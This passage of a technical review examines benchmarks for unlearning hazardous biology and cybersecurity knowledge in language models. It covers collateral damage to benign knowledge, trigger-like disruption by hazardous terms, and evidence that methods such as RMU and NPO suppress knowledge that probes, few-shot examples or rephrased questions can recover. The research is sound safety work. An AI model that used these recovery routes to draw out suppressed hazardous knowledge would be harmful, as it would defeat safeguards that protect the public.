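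A sample of 100 questions is enough for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for Zephyr-7B's 51-point drop under RMU runs from about 41 to 61 points. The sample is too small to distinguish between methods with similar scores, and four questions per category are too few to determine which topics had the largest drops.

Despite the missing biology review, the answer key is probably mostly right, since two unaltered models agreed with 98 and 100 of the marked answers. But those scores cast doubt on the claim that the questions test expertise. Llama-3-8B answered every supposedly PhD-level question correctly, even though it got a quarter of the school and college biology questions wrong. The wrong options may be implausible, or the right ones may stand out in some way. Showing models the options without the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did for WMDP-Bio, would help to show whether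 the options give away the answers.

If the questions do give away their answers, a model that scores 26% on them has lost more than specialist facts, since it can no longer use clues that require little virology. Another experiment by Diamant and colleagues also suggests this broader loss. They placed sample questions and answers from the adjacent set before each adjacent question. The unaltered models still scored 99% and 100%, but all eight models altered by methods other than ELM scored exactly 25%, including the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which had scored 47% without the samples. Random guessing would almost never give all eight models exactly 25 out of 100, so each was probably choosing the same letter every time, from a key in which every letter is correct equally often.

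The ELM version of Zephyr-7B did the reverse. With sample questions from the adjacent set, its adjacent score rose from 28% to 93%, so it had kept most of this knowledge and had merely stopped showing it. Its WMDP-Bio score rose too, from 27% to 47%. Compared with the unaltered model given the same kind of samples, it retained 92% of its adjacent score and 56% of its hazard score. The method with the smallest gap on Zephyr-7B now had a much larger one, at the price of recovering more than half of the hazardous knowledge. (Someone who asks the model a plain question still gets the 28% version.)

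The cybersecurity results make it less likely that poor biology questions produced the main finding. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the expert-reviewed cybersecurity set from 96% to 46%, almost the same fall as in biology. However, expert review did not remove the mismatch in difficulty, which was even wider than in biology. The unaltered models scored 96% and 97% on the reviewed set, compared with 42% and 44% on the hazardous cybersecurity questions.

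General biology questions can match WMDP-Bio's difficulty much more closely. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 55.3% on both WMDP-Bio and a set of school and college biology questions before RMU. Afterward, it kept 9% of its hazard score and 79% of its general biology score. An adjacent set that matched WMDP-Bio this closely would be a much better test than WMDP++. One way to create such a set would be to have GPT-5.2 write many more questions and then discard the easiest, using other unaltered models to judge difficulty.

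### Other ways to find neighbouring questions

Other researchers have defined the neighbourhood of WMDP-Bio differently. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* starts from the hazardous papers and *RippleBench* from Wikipedia. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, reuse MMLU's virology questions. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing when models refuse, includes small groups of benign prompts on themes close to the boundary, such as the structure and life cycles of viruses. (Ling and colleagues keep the benign question ordinary and put hazardous text beside it, which is a different test.)

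| | Size | Where the questions come from | What keeps them benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant and colleagues | 100 | 25 categories drawn from WMDP-Bio | Three language models judge potential for harm |
| *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* | 105 | Keywords from 200 papers in the forget set | A filter removes questions that a forget-set text could answer |
| *RippleBench* | 352,961 | Wikipedia articles near 584 WMDP topics | Only distance from the topic |
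| Lee and colleagues | 166 | MMLU virology | Existing exam questions |
| *BioTIER* | 6 per theme | Chosen themes, near and far | Conceptual subject matter |

The first of these alternatives supports WMDP++. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* tested the same released RMU version of Zephyr-7B with questions that required written answers, so the model had no options to compare. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning, the average fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers got the lowest grade, which none had received before. Since the two question sets have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that RMU badly damaged safe knowledge near its target.

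The filter behind those 105 questions is stricter than the WMDP++ safety test. It removed all but 105 of 1,000 candidates, probably because the hazardous papers contain so much harmless biology. It would exclude even a basic question about what COVID-19 is if a paper in the forget set answered it. Those 105 questions therefore do not measure the loss of benign facts that appear in hazardous papers, although people may need those facts just as much.

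On a second set of 75 questions in the same paper, 98.7% of the altered model's answers got the lowest grade. This figure is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers trained another model to search for questions that would produce them.

*RippleBench* seems to contradict WMDP++. It tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and found that performance fell much less on questions about neighbouring topics than on the WMDP-Bio questions. Performance also fell much less even on new questions about the WMDP-Bio topics themselves. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly suppresses particular phrasings and leaves the underlying concepts in place.

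A skewed answer key may explain part of the difference. In *RippleBench*, C is the correct answer to 44% of the questions and B to 38%. The researchers say this does not affect comparisons of a model before and after unlearning, because both versions answer the same questions. But a broken model that always answers C would score 44%, compared with 25% on a balanced test. This is a serious concern because several altered models in WMDP++ seem to have picked one letter throughout. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

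The questions also differ in kind. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them from facts in Wikipedia articles, and these facts probably appear in many places in models' training data. Crowd workers confirmed that the questions matched their topics and that the facts helped people answer them, but they saw only questions that a language model had classed as easy, so their approval is little evidence of the quality of the specialist questions. Both findings could be true if unlearning damages knowledge of rarer facts but not of widely repeated ones, but WMDP++'s easy questions do not fit that explanation well.

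Lee and colleagues have the opposite difficulty problem to WMDP++. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 53.6% on MMLU virology and 79.2% on WMDP-Bio before any change, so the control was much harder than the hazard items. (Many of its marked answers are also wrong.) They combine two quantities into one score: the share of the WMDP-Bio score that a method removes and the share of the virology score that it keeps. Neither is corrected for guessing. A model that guessed every answer would seem to have removed 68% of the hazard score and kept 47% of the virology score. Their formula, the harmonic mean, would give it 0.55:

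2 × 0.68 × 0.47 / (0.68 + 0.47) ≈ 0.55

NPO scored 0.51 on this measure, so it did worse than guessing would have done.

They also removed the answer options and had the models write their answers, which avoids the guessing problem. RMU lowered the share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4% on WMDP-Bio and from 34.3% to 24.7% on virology. The model therefore kept 20% of its WMDP-Bio score and 72% of its virology score after RMU, compared with 6% and 16% after NPO. This is RMU's best result on any of these adjacent sets, but it comes from a single run.

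Tuning is a likely reason, because Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings by the combined score, which rises when a model retains virology knowledge. This suggests that developers could preserve more adjacent knowledge by measuring it during tuning. However, the 166 virology questions are no longer an independent test, since the chosen settings may partly suit those particular questions. A developer who tunes on adjacent questions needs a separate set of questions for the final score.

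The Llama results in WMDP++ also warrant caution because RMU's scores may vary widely between runs. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, RMU's combined score had a standard deviation of 0.005 on Qwen2.5-14B but 0.256 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average was 0.455. If Llama-3-8B is similarly unstable, running RMU again with the same settings could give a very different adjacent score.

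## Can a model still answer benign questions when hazardous terms appear beside them?

After unlearning with RMU, a model often fails to answer benign questions when hazardous terms appear beside them. When researchers put a virus's name among the wrong answers to MMLU questions, the unlearned Zephyr-7B's score fell by between 5 and 28 points, depending on the experiment. When they put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question, the score fell almost to the level of random guessing. Without the added text, the same model scored nearly as well on MMLU as it had before unlearning.

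These tests keep the benign question and its correct answer fixed and change only the surrounding text. Each question serves as its own control, which holds difficulty nearly constant. WMDP++ could not match questions this strictly, because its adjacent questions were much easier than the hazardous ones. Added text can still make a question slightly easier or harder for any model, so the unaltered model has to answer the modified questions too.

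### Why separate questions overstate success

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that unlearning benchmarks overstate success because they ask hazardous and benign questions separately. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. A method can do well on it just by telling the two kinds of question apart.

A simple classifier, trained on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and used as a filter on the other half, lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 31.7% and left MMLU virology at 49.4%. RMU's scores were 31.2% and 25.9%, so the filter looks far more selective, although it removed no knowledge. ECO, a published method that also relies on a classifier, depended on the heading above each question, where the word "college" often identified the MMLU questions. Without the heading, its classifier was right only 37% of the time.

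Real questions can be benign and still involve hazardous substances. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a weapon.

Thaker and colleagues therefore modified MMLU by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The unaltered Zephyr-7B generally did better on the modified questions. RMU's score fell by about 28 points overall and by nearly 30 in college biology, where it had seemed almost undamaged. Its virology score fell less, but only because RMU had already reduced it to chance level.

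### BLUR and its missing baseline

Hu and colleagues built the BLUR benchmark around such overlaps. For its biology and chemistry version, they removed the answer options from WMDP questions and dropped any question that made no sense without its options. They also generated 713 benign questions in seven college subjects, from astronomy to sociology, and attached a random one to each hazardous question. The model had to write an answer to both.

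The score measures how much of the unaltered model's answer to the benign question reappears in the altered model's answer:

score = words shared in the same order / words in the unaltered model's answer

With five unlearning methods, this score was 69–84% lower when a hazardous question accompanied the benign one. With SCRUB, for example, it fell from 0.33 to 0.10. Hu and colleagues concluded that popular methods retain benign knowledge poorly when a prompt contains both kinds of question.

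However, they reported no score for the unaltered model on the combined questions. Ling and colleagues later reported a score of only 0.24, compared with 1 by definition for the benign question alone. This 76% fall is in the middle of the range for the altered models, and close to RMU's fall of 77%. An unaltered model scores low on this measure because it has to use part of its answer for the other question and may word the rest differently. The combined questions therefore give little evidence that unlearning made hazardous text more disruptive.

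Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, used a better control for this purpose. They compared how models answered benign questions placed beside a forget question with how they answered benign questions placed beside another benign one. Most of their results come from models trained to forget invented authors. Some of these models had learned to reply "I don't know" to forget questions, and they often failed the second of two benign questions too, doing worse on it than on a forget question asked alone. Neither benign question concerned the forgotten authors, so the models were failing at two-question prompts in general.

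With methods that do not train a fixed reply, a single forget question spoiled the benign answer beside it. Jeung and colleagues score each method by subtracting its forget score from its benign score within mixed prompts, counting negative results as zero. Most methods scored close to zero. Training on mixed prompts raised the score to 0.55 for the "I don't know" approach, so models can learn to treat the two kinds of question differently.

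BLUR's other test is closer to the original virus-name experiment. It replaces a wrong MMLU option with a term from a long list taken from the forget papers, instead of using the same term every time. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB hardly changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make hazardous terms less probable, which would make the new wrong option easier to reject.

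*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking. With "SARS-CoV-2" as the new option, RMU and two closely related methods lost an average of 23% of the original model's score, while six preference-based methods, including versions of NPO, lost an average of 43%. The two papers tuned their methods separately, so the settings may matter more than the type of method.

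### Three tests with a fixed benign answer

The most thorough study of this kind is the paper in which Ling and colleagues introduced Retain-Anchored Attraction, an unlearning method that they abbreviate to RA². They define the loss near the hazard as

Δ = U_plain − U_adjacent

where U_plain is a model's average score on benign questions and U_adjacent is its average score after the evaluator has added hazard-related text. A model with Δ near zero is as useful beside hazardous text as it is elsewhere. They estimated U_adjacent in three ways:

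- Perturbed MMLU replaces one wrong option with a term such as "SARS-CoV-2".
- The prefix test puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, and counts only the answer to the MMLU question.
- The paired-cue test puts a short label before an MMLU question, either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk". The question itself can be about something as remote as inventory accounting.

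The table shows results for Zephyr-7B in per cent. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with extra training to stop the hazardous knowledge from resurfacing. The WMDP column is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| | Plain MMLU | Perturbed | After a WMDP example | Hazard-adjacent cue | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
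| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 | 28.3 |
| NPO | 54.2 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 48.4 | 29.9 |

Each altered model's row in the table comes from a single run. Ling and colleagues also averaged ten runs for RMU, RMU-LAT and RA², and the MMLU-based averages are all within about a point of the table's values.

Of the four altered models, RMU-LAT scores highest on plain MMLU but lowest on every test with added text. A developer who chose a method by plain MMLU score would have picked the one that hazardous terms disrupt most.

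Ling and colleagues left plain NPO out of their main comparison and included it only in a later experiment on combining methods. There, NPO did slightly better than RA² after a WMDP example, although its plain MMLU score was lower. RA² is clearly better than RMU on these tests, but its lead over other methods is less certain.

A second model, Qwen3-8B, scored 72.9% on plain MMLU before unlearning, 66.6% after RA² and 57.3% after RMU. When a WMDP example came before the MMLU question, the scores were 50.6% with RA² and 44.5% with RMU. RA² still scored higher, but its drop (Δ) was larger, at 16.0 points compared with 12.8 for RMU. The unaltered Qwen3-8B's score did not drop.

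### How much would an unaltered model lose?

The formula for Δ compares an altered model only with itself. Subtracting the unaltered model's Δ removes the effect that the added text has on any model, altered or not.

| Δ in percentage points | Perturbed | After a WMDP example | Hazard-adjacent cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −3.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| RMU | 4.9 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| RMU minus unaltered | 7.9 | 24.8 | 1.4 |
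| RA² | 0.9 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| RA² minus unaltered | 3.9 | 11.4 | −4.6 |

The perturbed questions are easier for the unaltered model because it can usually rule out a virus as the answer to a question on, say, abstract algebra. That leaves three options to guess from. If the model knows 44% of the answers, as its plain score implies, its expected score rises from 58% to about 63%:

0.44 + 0.56 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

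The actual score was 61.1%. The virus name did reduce RA²'s accuracy, even though its score barely changed, because the test was easier and the score should have risen.

Putting a WMDP example before each MMLU question has by far the largest effect, and the unaltered model's small drop cannot explain it. With scores corrected for chance, RMU kept 95% of the unaltered model's score on plain MMLU and 14% after a WMDP example. For RA², the figures were 95% and 58%. A harmless example of the same length before each question would be a useful further control, because an altered model might be more sensitive than the original to any preceding text.

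The paired-cue test includes such a control, but its accuracy results are weak evidence. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 64 questions, on which the unaltered model would have answered 34 correctly, RMU 32 and RA² 36. Each score has a standard error of about six points, and repeating the training ten times does not reduce it, because the questions stay the same. Most of RMU's apparent 6.4-point loss relative to plain MMLU also appears in the unaltered model. This shared drop may reflect a harder selection of questions, since plain MMLU covers the whole exam.

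Ling and colleagues also use the paired cues in a way that does isolate the wording. For each prompt, they measure how far the altered model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D have moved from the unaltered model's. They then subtract the movement under the harmless cue from the movement under the hazard-adjacent one:

cue gap = average of (movement with "biosecurity risk" − movement with "general biology")

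The gap was 1.44 for RMU, 2.54 for RMU-LAT and 0.60 for RA². Two words about biosecurity therefore disrupted RMU more than two words about general biology, even though its accuracy barely fell. A small gap can also mean that the method ruined the model under both cues, as gradient ascent did with a gap of only 0.07.

### The chlorophyll question

A note mentioning biosecurity can make a model fail a simple question after RMU. Zephyr-7B still named chlorophyll after RMU when asked which pigment makes plants green. When Ling and colleagues added a note saying that the question appeared in a biosecurity review and that no operational instructions were needed, the RMU model's answer began "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model named chlorophyll. With a similar note before a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, the RMU model wrote about a group of people involved in three accidents.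 The RA² model correctly named red blood cells, though some of its words were garbled.

These examples are probably more dramatic than most. On 500 MMLU questions that followed a WMDP example, RMU never produced empty, very short or highly repetitive text when writing out its answers. Its answers had an 18% overlap with the correct ones, compared with 28% for the unaltered model and 21% for RA². This loss looks milder than the one in the multiple-choice results. On the perturbed questions, RMU's written answers were no worse than the unaltered model's.

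### Where the activations land

Dang and colleagues compare the problem to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training so that certain words make it misbehave. RMU unintentionally turns common terms in the hazardous text into triggers for meaningless activations. When such a term appears in a benign question, it disturbs the activations the model uses to compute its answer.

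In their analysis, the trigger adds a small random shift with variance η to the activations. The model's output then shifts randomly with variance η JᵀJ, where J describes how strongly the output responds to those activations. A longer target vector in RMU should increase η and so make benign answers less reliable. In their experiments, scores on perturbed MMLU did tend to fall as they lengthened the target with the layer fixed.

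The proposed remedy adds a little random noise to the activations that the model must reproduce on benign text, so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances. This left WMDP and plain MMLU scores stable. It recovered 66% of the lost accuracy on average across RMU and two related methods, but only 34% for RMU alone.

Ling and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. They assume that the activations of ordinary text near any given point lie close to a flat patch, and that later layers can make sense only of activations near such patches. The distance from the patch is

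D(h) = ‖N(h − μ)‖²

where *h* is an activation, μ is the average of the benign activations nearby, and N keeps only the part of the difference that points away from the patch. Suppose the patch is the floor of a room. An activation that moves across the floor from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) still has a D of 0, but one that rises to (1, 0, 5) has a D of 25. RMU's random target takes no account of the floor, so it almost certainly pulls activations off it.

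RA² moves the activations of hazardous text towards those of benign text instead:

1. Run the model on Wikitext and pick 5,000 widely spaced activations as anchors.
2. For each hazardous token, find the three anchors whose directions are closest to that of its activation, and give the closest one the most weight.
3. Train the model to turn the token's activation towards those anchors.
4. At the next layer, keep the activations on benign text close to those of the original model.

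For a token with activation *h* and anchors r₁, r₂ and r₃, the loss in step 3 is

attraction loss = Σ wⱼ (1 − cos(h, rⱼ))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. If the three cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights *w* are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the token moves towards a blend of the three anchors.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that changed only the direction in which training pushes hazardous activations. The push is toward the anchors at 0° and away from them at 180°.

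| Direction | WMDP | Plain MMLU | Perturbed | After a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 33.8 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 28.5 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| 180° | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

As the direction turns away from the anchors, scores on benign questions placed beside hazardous text fall sharply, while plain MMLU scores barely change and the hazard score varies by only about two points. This is convincing evidence that direction affects how well a model answers benign questions beside hazardous text.

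When Ling and colleagues increased the strength of the push by a third at 0°, the WMDP score fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, and the score after a WMDP example fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, only about three points above RMU's. Some of RA²'s advantage may therefore come from slightly weaker unlearning, although the run in the earlier table scored 43.0% after a WMDP example with a WMDP score of 28.3%.

NPO is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to Ling and colleagues' analysis, it also pushes activations away without giving them a suitable destination, yet it performed well when a WMDP example preceded the benign question. Adding anchors to NPO raised that score from 45.3% to 49.1%, so anchors may be useful even if the theory is incomplete.

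### A trigger is different from lost knowledge

If a model names chlorophyll when a question appears alone but writes nonsense when the same question follows a note about biosecurity, the model still has the fact, but something in the note has stopped it from using it. This harms users. For example, a student who pastes in a virology paper and asks for help with its statistics could get a bad answer from a model that can otherwise do statistics well.

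The safe virology questions in WMDP++ already use the technical vocabulary of the forget set, so they contain hazardous terms without any added text. The low scores on them could come from lost knowledge or from the vocabulary setting off the same disturbance. An evaluator could test this by rewriting some of the benign questions in everyday language and giving both versions to the altered and unaltered models. If only the altered model did much better on the plain versions, vocabulary would be a large part of the problem.

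A good score on MMLU questions placed beside hazardous text does not show that a model has kept its knowledge of safe virology. Most MMLU questions are about other subjects, so a model could answer them correctly next to a virus's name and still know no virology. The noise method and RA² both used Wikitext as their retain set, so they may stop hazardous terms from disrupting benign answers without restoring any lost specialist knowledge.

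## Has the knowledge gone, or only the ability to show it?

A model that has stopped answering hazardous questions can get exactly the same scores as a model that has forgotten the answers. Benign controls can therefore show what else has changed, but not why the hazard score fell. The filter that Thaker and colleagues tested looked more selective than RMU, although it removed no knowledge. A perfect filter that answered hazardous questions at random would lower the WMDP-Bio score to 25% and leave every benign control unchanged, including a perfectly matched set of safe virology questions.

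Knowledge is *suppressed* when a model still holds it but no longer shows it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) contrasts suppression with removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. It warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do to meet legal requirements.

A method designed to remove knowledge may only suppress it. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, this is true of gradient ascent, which in effect turns the forget texts into a signal that triggers the unlearned behaviour. It also says that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge in expected use. That is reasonable for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. The argument is weaker for hazardous biology, where the people who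 cause concern are not using the model as expected, and weakest for models that anyone can download and alter.

### Silence is not the same as ignorance

An early attempt to separate the two came from Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They scored each model twice, once over all the questions and once over only the questions it actually answered. The two scores are related:

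accuracy over all questions = share answered × accuracy when answering

Dividing the first score by the second therefore gives the share of questions that a model answered. These are the WMDP-Bio results in per cent:

| | All questions | Answered questions | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unaltered | 66.3 | 66.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 39.1 | 37 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 68.9 | 27 |
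| Llama-3-8B, unaltered | 71.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 29.6 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 59.4 | 5 |

After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr-7B did not answer nearly three quarters of the questions, yet it got 69% of the rest right, slightly more than the original model's overall score. It may have answered only the easier questions, but the score is still hard to explain if the model had lost its knowledge of the subject.

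RMU left less knowledge on show. Zephyr-7B's 39.1% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but always choosing the longest option would score 46%, so it is weak evidence of remaining knowledge. The same altered model scored 31.2% when Li and colleagues took its most probable letter as the answer to every question. If it would have chosen the same letters for the questions it answered, its accuracy on the others must have been close to chance:

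(31.2 − 14.6) / 0.627 ≈ 26%

When the model did not answer, it therefore had little knowledge that a multiple-choice test could have detected. It might still have held the knowledge in a form that did not affect which letter it chose.

Doshi and Stickland chose their settings in a way that made the altered models more likely to give no answer. They looked for models that scored below 20% on the target questions, except for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had released. A model that had forgotten the material and guessed would score about 25%, so it would not meet this requirement.

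Doshi and Stickland also put the questions in different forms, which in some cases raised the score more than tenfold. Part of such a rise can come from the model answering more of the questions. The most effective change doubled the WMDP-Bio score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 29.3%. The whole improvement came from the model answering 91% of the questions, up from 37%, since its accuracy on those it answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%.

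### When all of biology is the target

In a second experiment, Doshi and Stickland tried to remove biology as a whole. Their forget set was Wikipedia articles from biology categories, and their retain set was articles on history, physics and philosophy. They measured success with ten MMLU subjects, including college biology and virology, so the usual benign controls became the target. They used the remaining MMLU subjects as the control.

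Zephyr-7B's score on the ten subjects fell from 64.6% to 9.7% with RMU and to 7.4% with LLMU. When the altered models did answer, they were right 38.6% and 47.2% of the time, respectively. The same methods can therefore suppress introductory biology when someone targets it.

The experiment gives another example of damage that a multiple-choice control misses. On Llama-3-8B, LLMU lowered the score on the non-biology subjects only from 64.1% to 60.7%. But it raised the model's perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from 13.6 to 2,870. A model with a perplexity that high has lost much of its command of ordinary prose, which a reader would not guess from the small drop in its exam score.

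### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A model can hold a fact in its activations without the fact affecting what it writes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves this by treating the model as a main network, which produces an activation, and a final decoder, which turns that activation into a score for every possible token.

Suppose the activation has two numbers, *x* and *s*, and *s* stores a sensitive fact. The decoder gives token A the score 2*x* + *s* and token B the score *x* + *s*. When *x* is 1, the scores are 2 and 1 if *s* is 0, and 7 and 6 if *s* is 5. Only the difference between scores affects the probabilities, so token A has a probability of 73% in both cases. Nobody could learn *s* from the output, but a different decoder could easily read it from the activation.

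The general result sets a limit on each side:

information visible in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

information held in the activation ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average position of the activation along one direction for each version of the fact, and ε measures how much the decoder responds to that direction. N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and τ² is the variance of unrelated noise. If ε is zero, the output carries no information through this direction, however much the activation holds. The proof establishes that knowledge can be completely suppressed without being removed, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

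Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of several altered models, using 80% of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. One question, from a set of news articles, asked what year a presenter had hosted a party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the new decoder for an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

Researchers removed the answer options from WMDP-Bio and had another language model grade the written answers. Of the three unlearning methods compared, RMU had the lowest, and therefore best, multiple-choice score (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), yet the most knowledge could be recovered from its hidden layers. By contrast, Li and colleagues found little in the RMU model in 2024, using a simpler probe that could only choose among the answer options.

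This result is harder to interpret because the new decoder was trained on about a thousand answers from the same field. It may have learned what a plausible answer looks like, and a grader who gives partial credit could reward that. Testing the decoder on a model that never had the knowledge would show whether this explains the result, but nobody has such a version of Zephyr-7B. A decoder trained in the same way on safe virology could show whether the collateral loss in virology was also suppression.

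Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a decoder. They copy the altered model's activations at one layer into the original model and check whether the original can still produce the answer. If it can, the knowledge was still in the activations. They then compare the result with what happens when the activations come from a model that never saw the facts:

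erasure at a layer = (fall in log-probability using the altered model) / (fall using the model that never saw the facts)

A value of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as if the model had never learned it. In one example, a model was trained to reply "I don't know" so that it would forget that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At one layer, the two falls were 0.299 and 1.299, and dividing the first by the second gives an erasure of 0.23. Across all the relevant layers the erasure was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still in the model.

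Researchers tested the method on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that had not. Given one model of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. But it has been easy to apply only to invented authors, because researchers can train a second model on data that leaves them out. For hazardous biology, models trained on filtered text might be a rough substitute for that second model. Without a reference model, the method can still rank altered models against one another, but its scores no longer have a fixed meaning.

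*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It restores the internal features that the original model used for a forgotten category. If the altered model then recognises the category again, unlearning had only suppressed that knowledge.

### TRIAGE and its three kinds of text

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, extend the idea of a benign control to measurements inside the model. TRIAGE does not test whether a fact is still there. It measures how much unlearning changed the way the model's weights respond to three kinds of text:

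- forget text, from the hazardous biology and cybersecurity sets
- adjacent text, harmless material from the same fields, which for biology is the PubMed retain set that Li and colleagues left unused
- generic text, from Wikitext

The main measure uses *Fisher information*, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. If a small change in a weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts some text, that weight has high Fisher information for the text. For weight *i*, the estimate is

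Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the weight, L is the model's loss on a text, and ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight does. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out. TRIAGE collects these values into one long list before unlearning and another afterwards, and calculates the relative shift:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

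With only two weights, the list might change from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5). The difference has length 0.5 and the original list has length 5, so the shift is 10%.

The *adjacency gap* is the shift on forget text minus the shift on adjacent text. A positive gap means that unlearning affected the target more than its harmless neighbours. TRIAGE then puts each altered model into the first of these classes that fits:

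1. **No-op:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
2. **Globally destructive:** the shift on generic text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts.
3. **Partially localised:** forget text shifts more than adjacent text.
4. **Collateral dominant:** adjacent text shifts at least as much as forget text.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods. The table gives the shifts in per cent for six of them on Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of RMU's random target, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer other responses over hazardous ones.

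| | Forget | Adjacent | Generic | Adjacency gap | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.00 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | +1.01 | Partially localised |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | −0.19 | Collateral dominant |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | −6.18 | Collateral dominant |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | −10.22 | Collateral dominant |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | −2.69 | Globally destructive |

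RMU was the only one of the 12 methods in the partially localised class. RMU, Adaptive RMU and DPO all barely affected Wikitext, so an evaluator who compared only forget and generic text would have found all three highly selective. But RMU affected the harmless adjacent text almost as strongly as its target, and DPO affected it more than twice as strongly as its target.

RMU's small advantage is not consistent in biology. The figures in the table average biology and cybersecurity, and in biology alone the shifts were 5.98% on forget text and 6.03% on adjacent text. The positive gap came from cybersecurity, where the adjacent figure was very uncertain (6.06%, plus or minus 2.38 points). A separate check of the method's stability gave 5.66% and 4.81% for the same biology texts, so the gap in biology seems to depend on the run. On Zephyr-7B, RMU was collateral dominant overall, but in biology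 it shifted forget text (28.3%) more than adjacent text (25.7%). The class labels are therefore a poor guide to biology, and the shifts for each topic are more informative.

Fisher information may not even track knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo included a Fisher-based measure among the 20 they compared. Given a model with the facts and a model without them, it ranked the two correctly only 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their version differs from TRIAGE's, and they tested it only on invented authors. But the result fits Ataee and Triantafillou's own statement that a large shift could reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows.

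### Where internal and behavioural measures disagree

To see what TRIAGE adds, Ataee and Triantafillou calculated a matching gap from test scores by subtracting the percentage fall in accuracy on three adjacent MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security) from the percentage fall on WMDP. Across the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, this behavioural gap was essentially unrelated to TRIAGE's internal gap, with a correlation of −0.13. For four methods, the two gaps had opposite signs. DPO had by far the largest shift on adjacent text, yet its adjacent score fell by 6.6%, less than the 9.3% fall in its hazard score.

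Small tests explain some of the disagreement. The behavioural gap came from samples of about 40 questions, on which RMU lowered the adjacent biology score from 77.5% to 60%. On the full college biology and virology tests, the RMU version answered 188 of 310 questions correctly, and a version that unlearning had hardly changed answered 199. Most of the apparent loss in biology was therefore sampling error.

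RMU also did much better in the full tests than in the 2024 experiments. Relative to the barely changed version, RMU kept about 85% of the chance-corrected virology score on Llama-3.1-8B and only 18% of the WMDP-Bio score. Adaptive RMU repeated the older pattern, keeping 88% of the college biology score but only 23% of the virology score.

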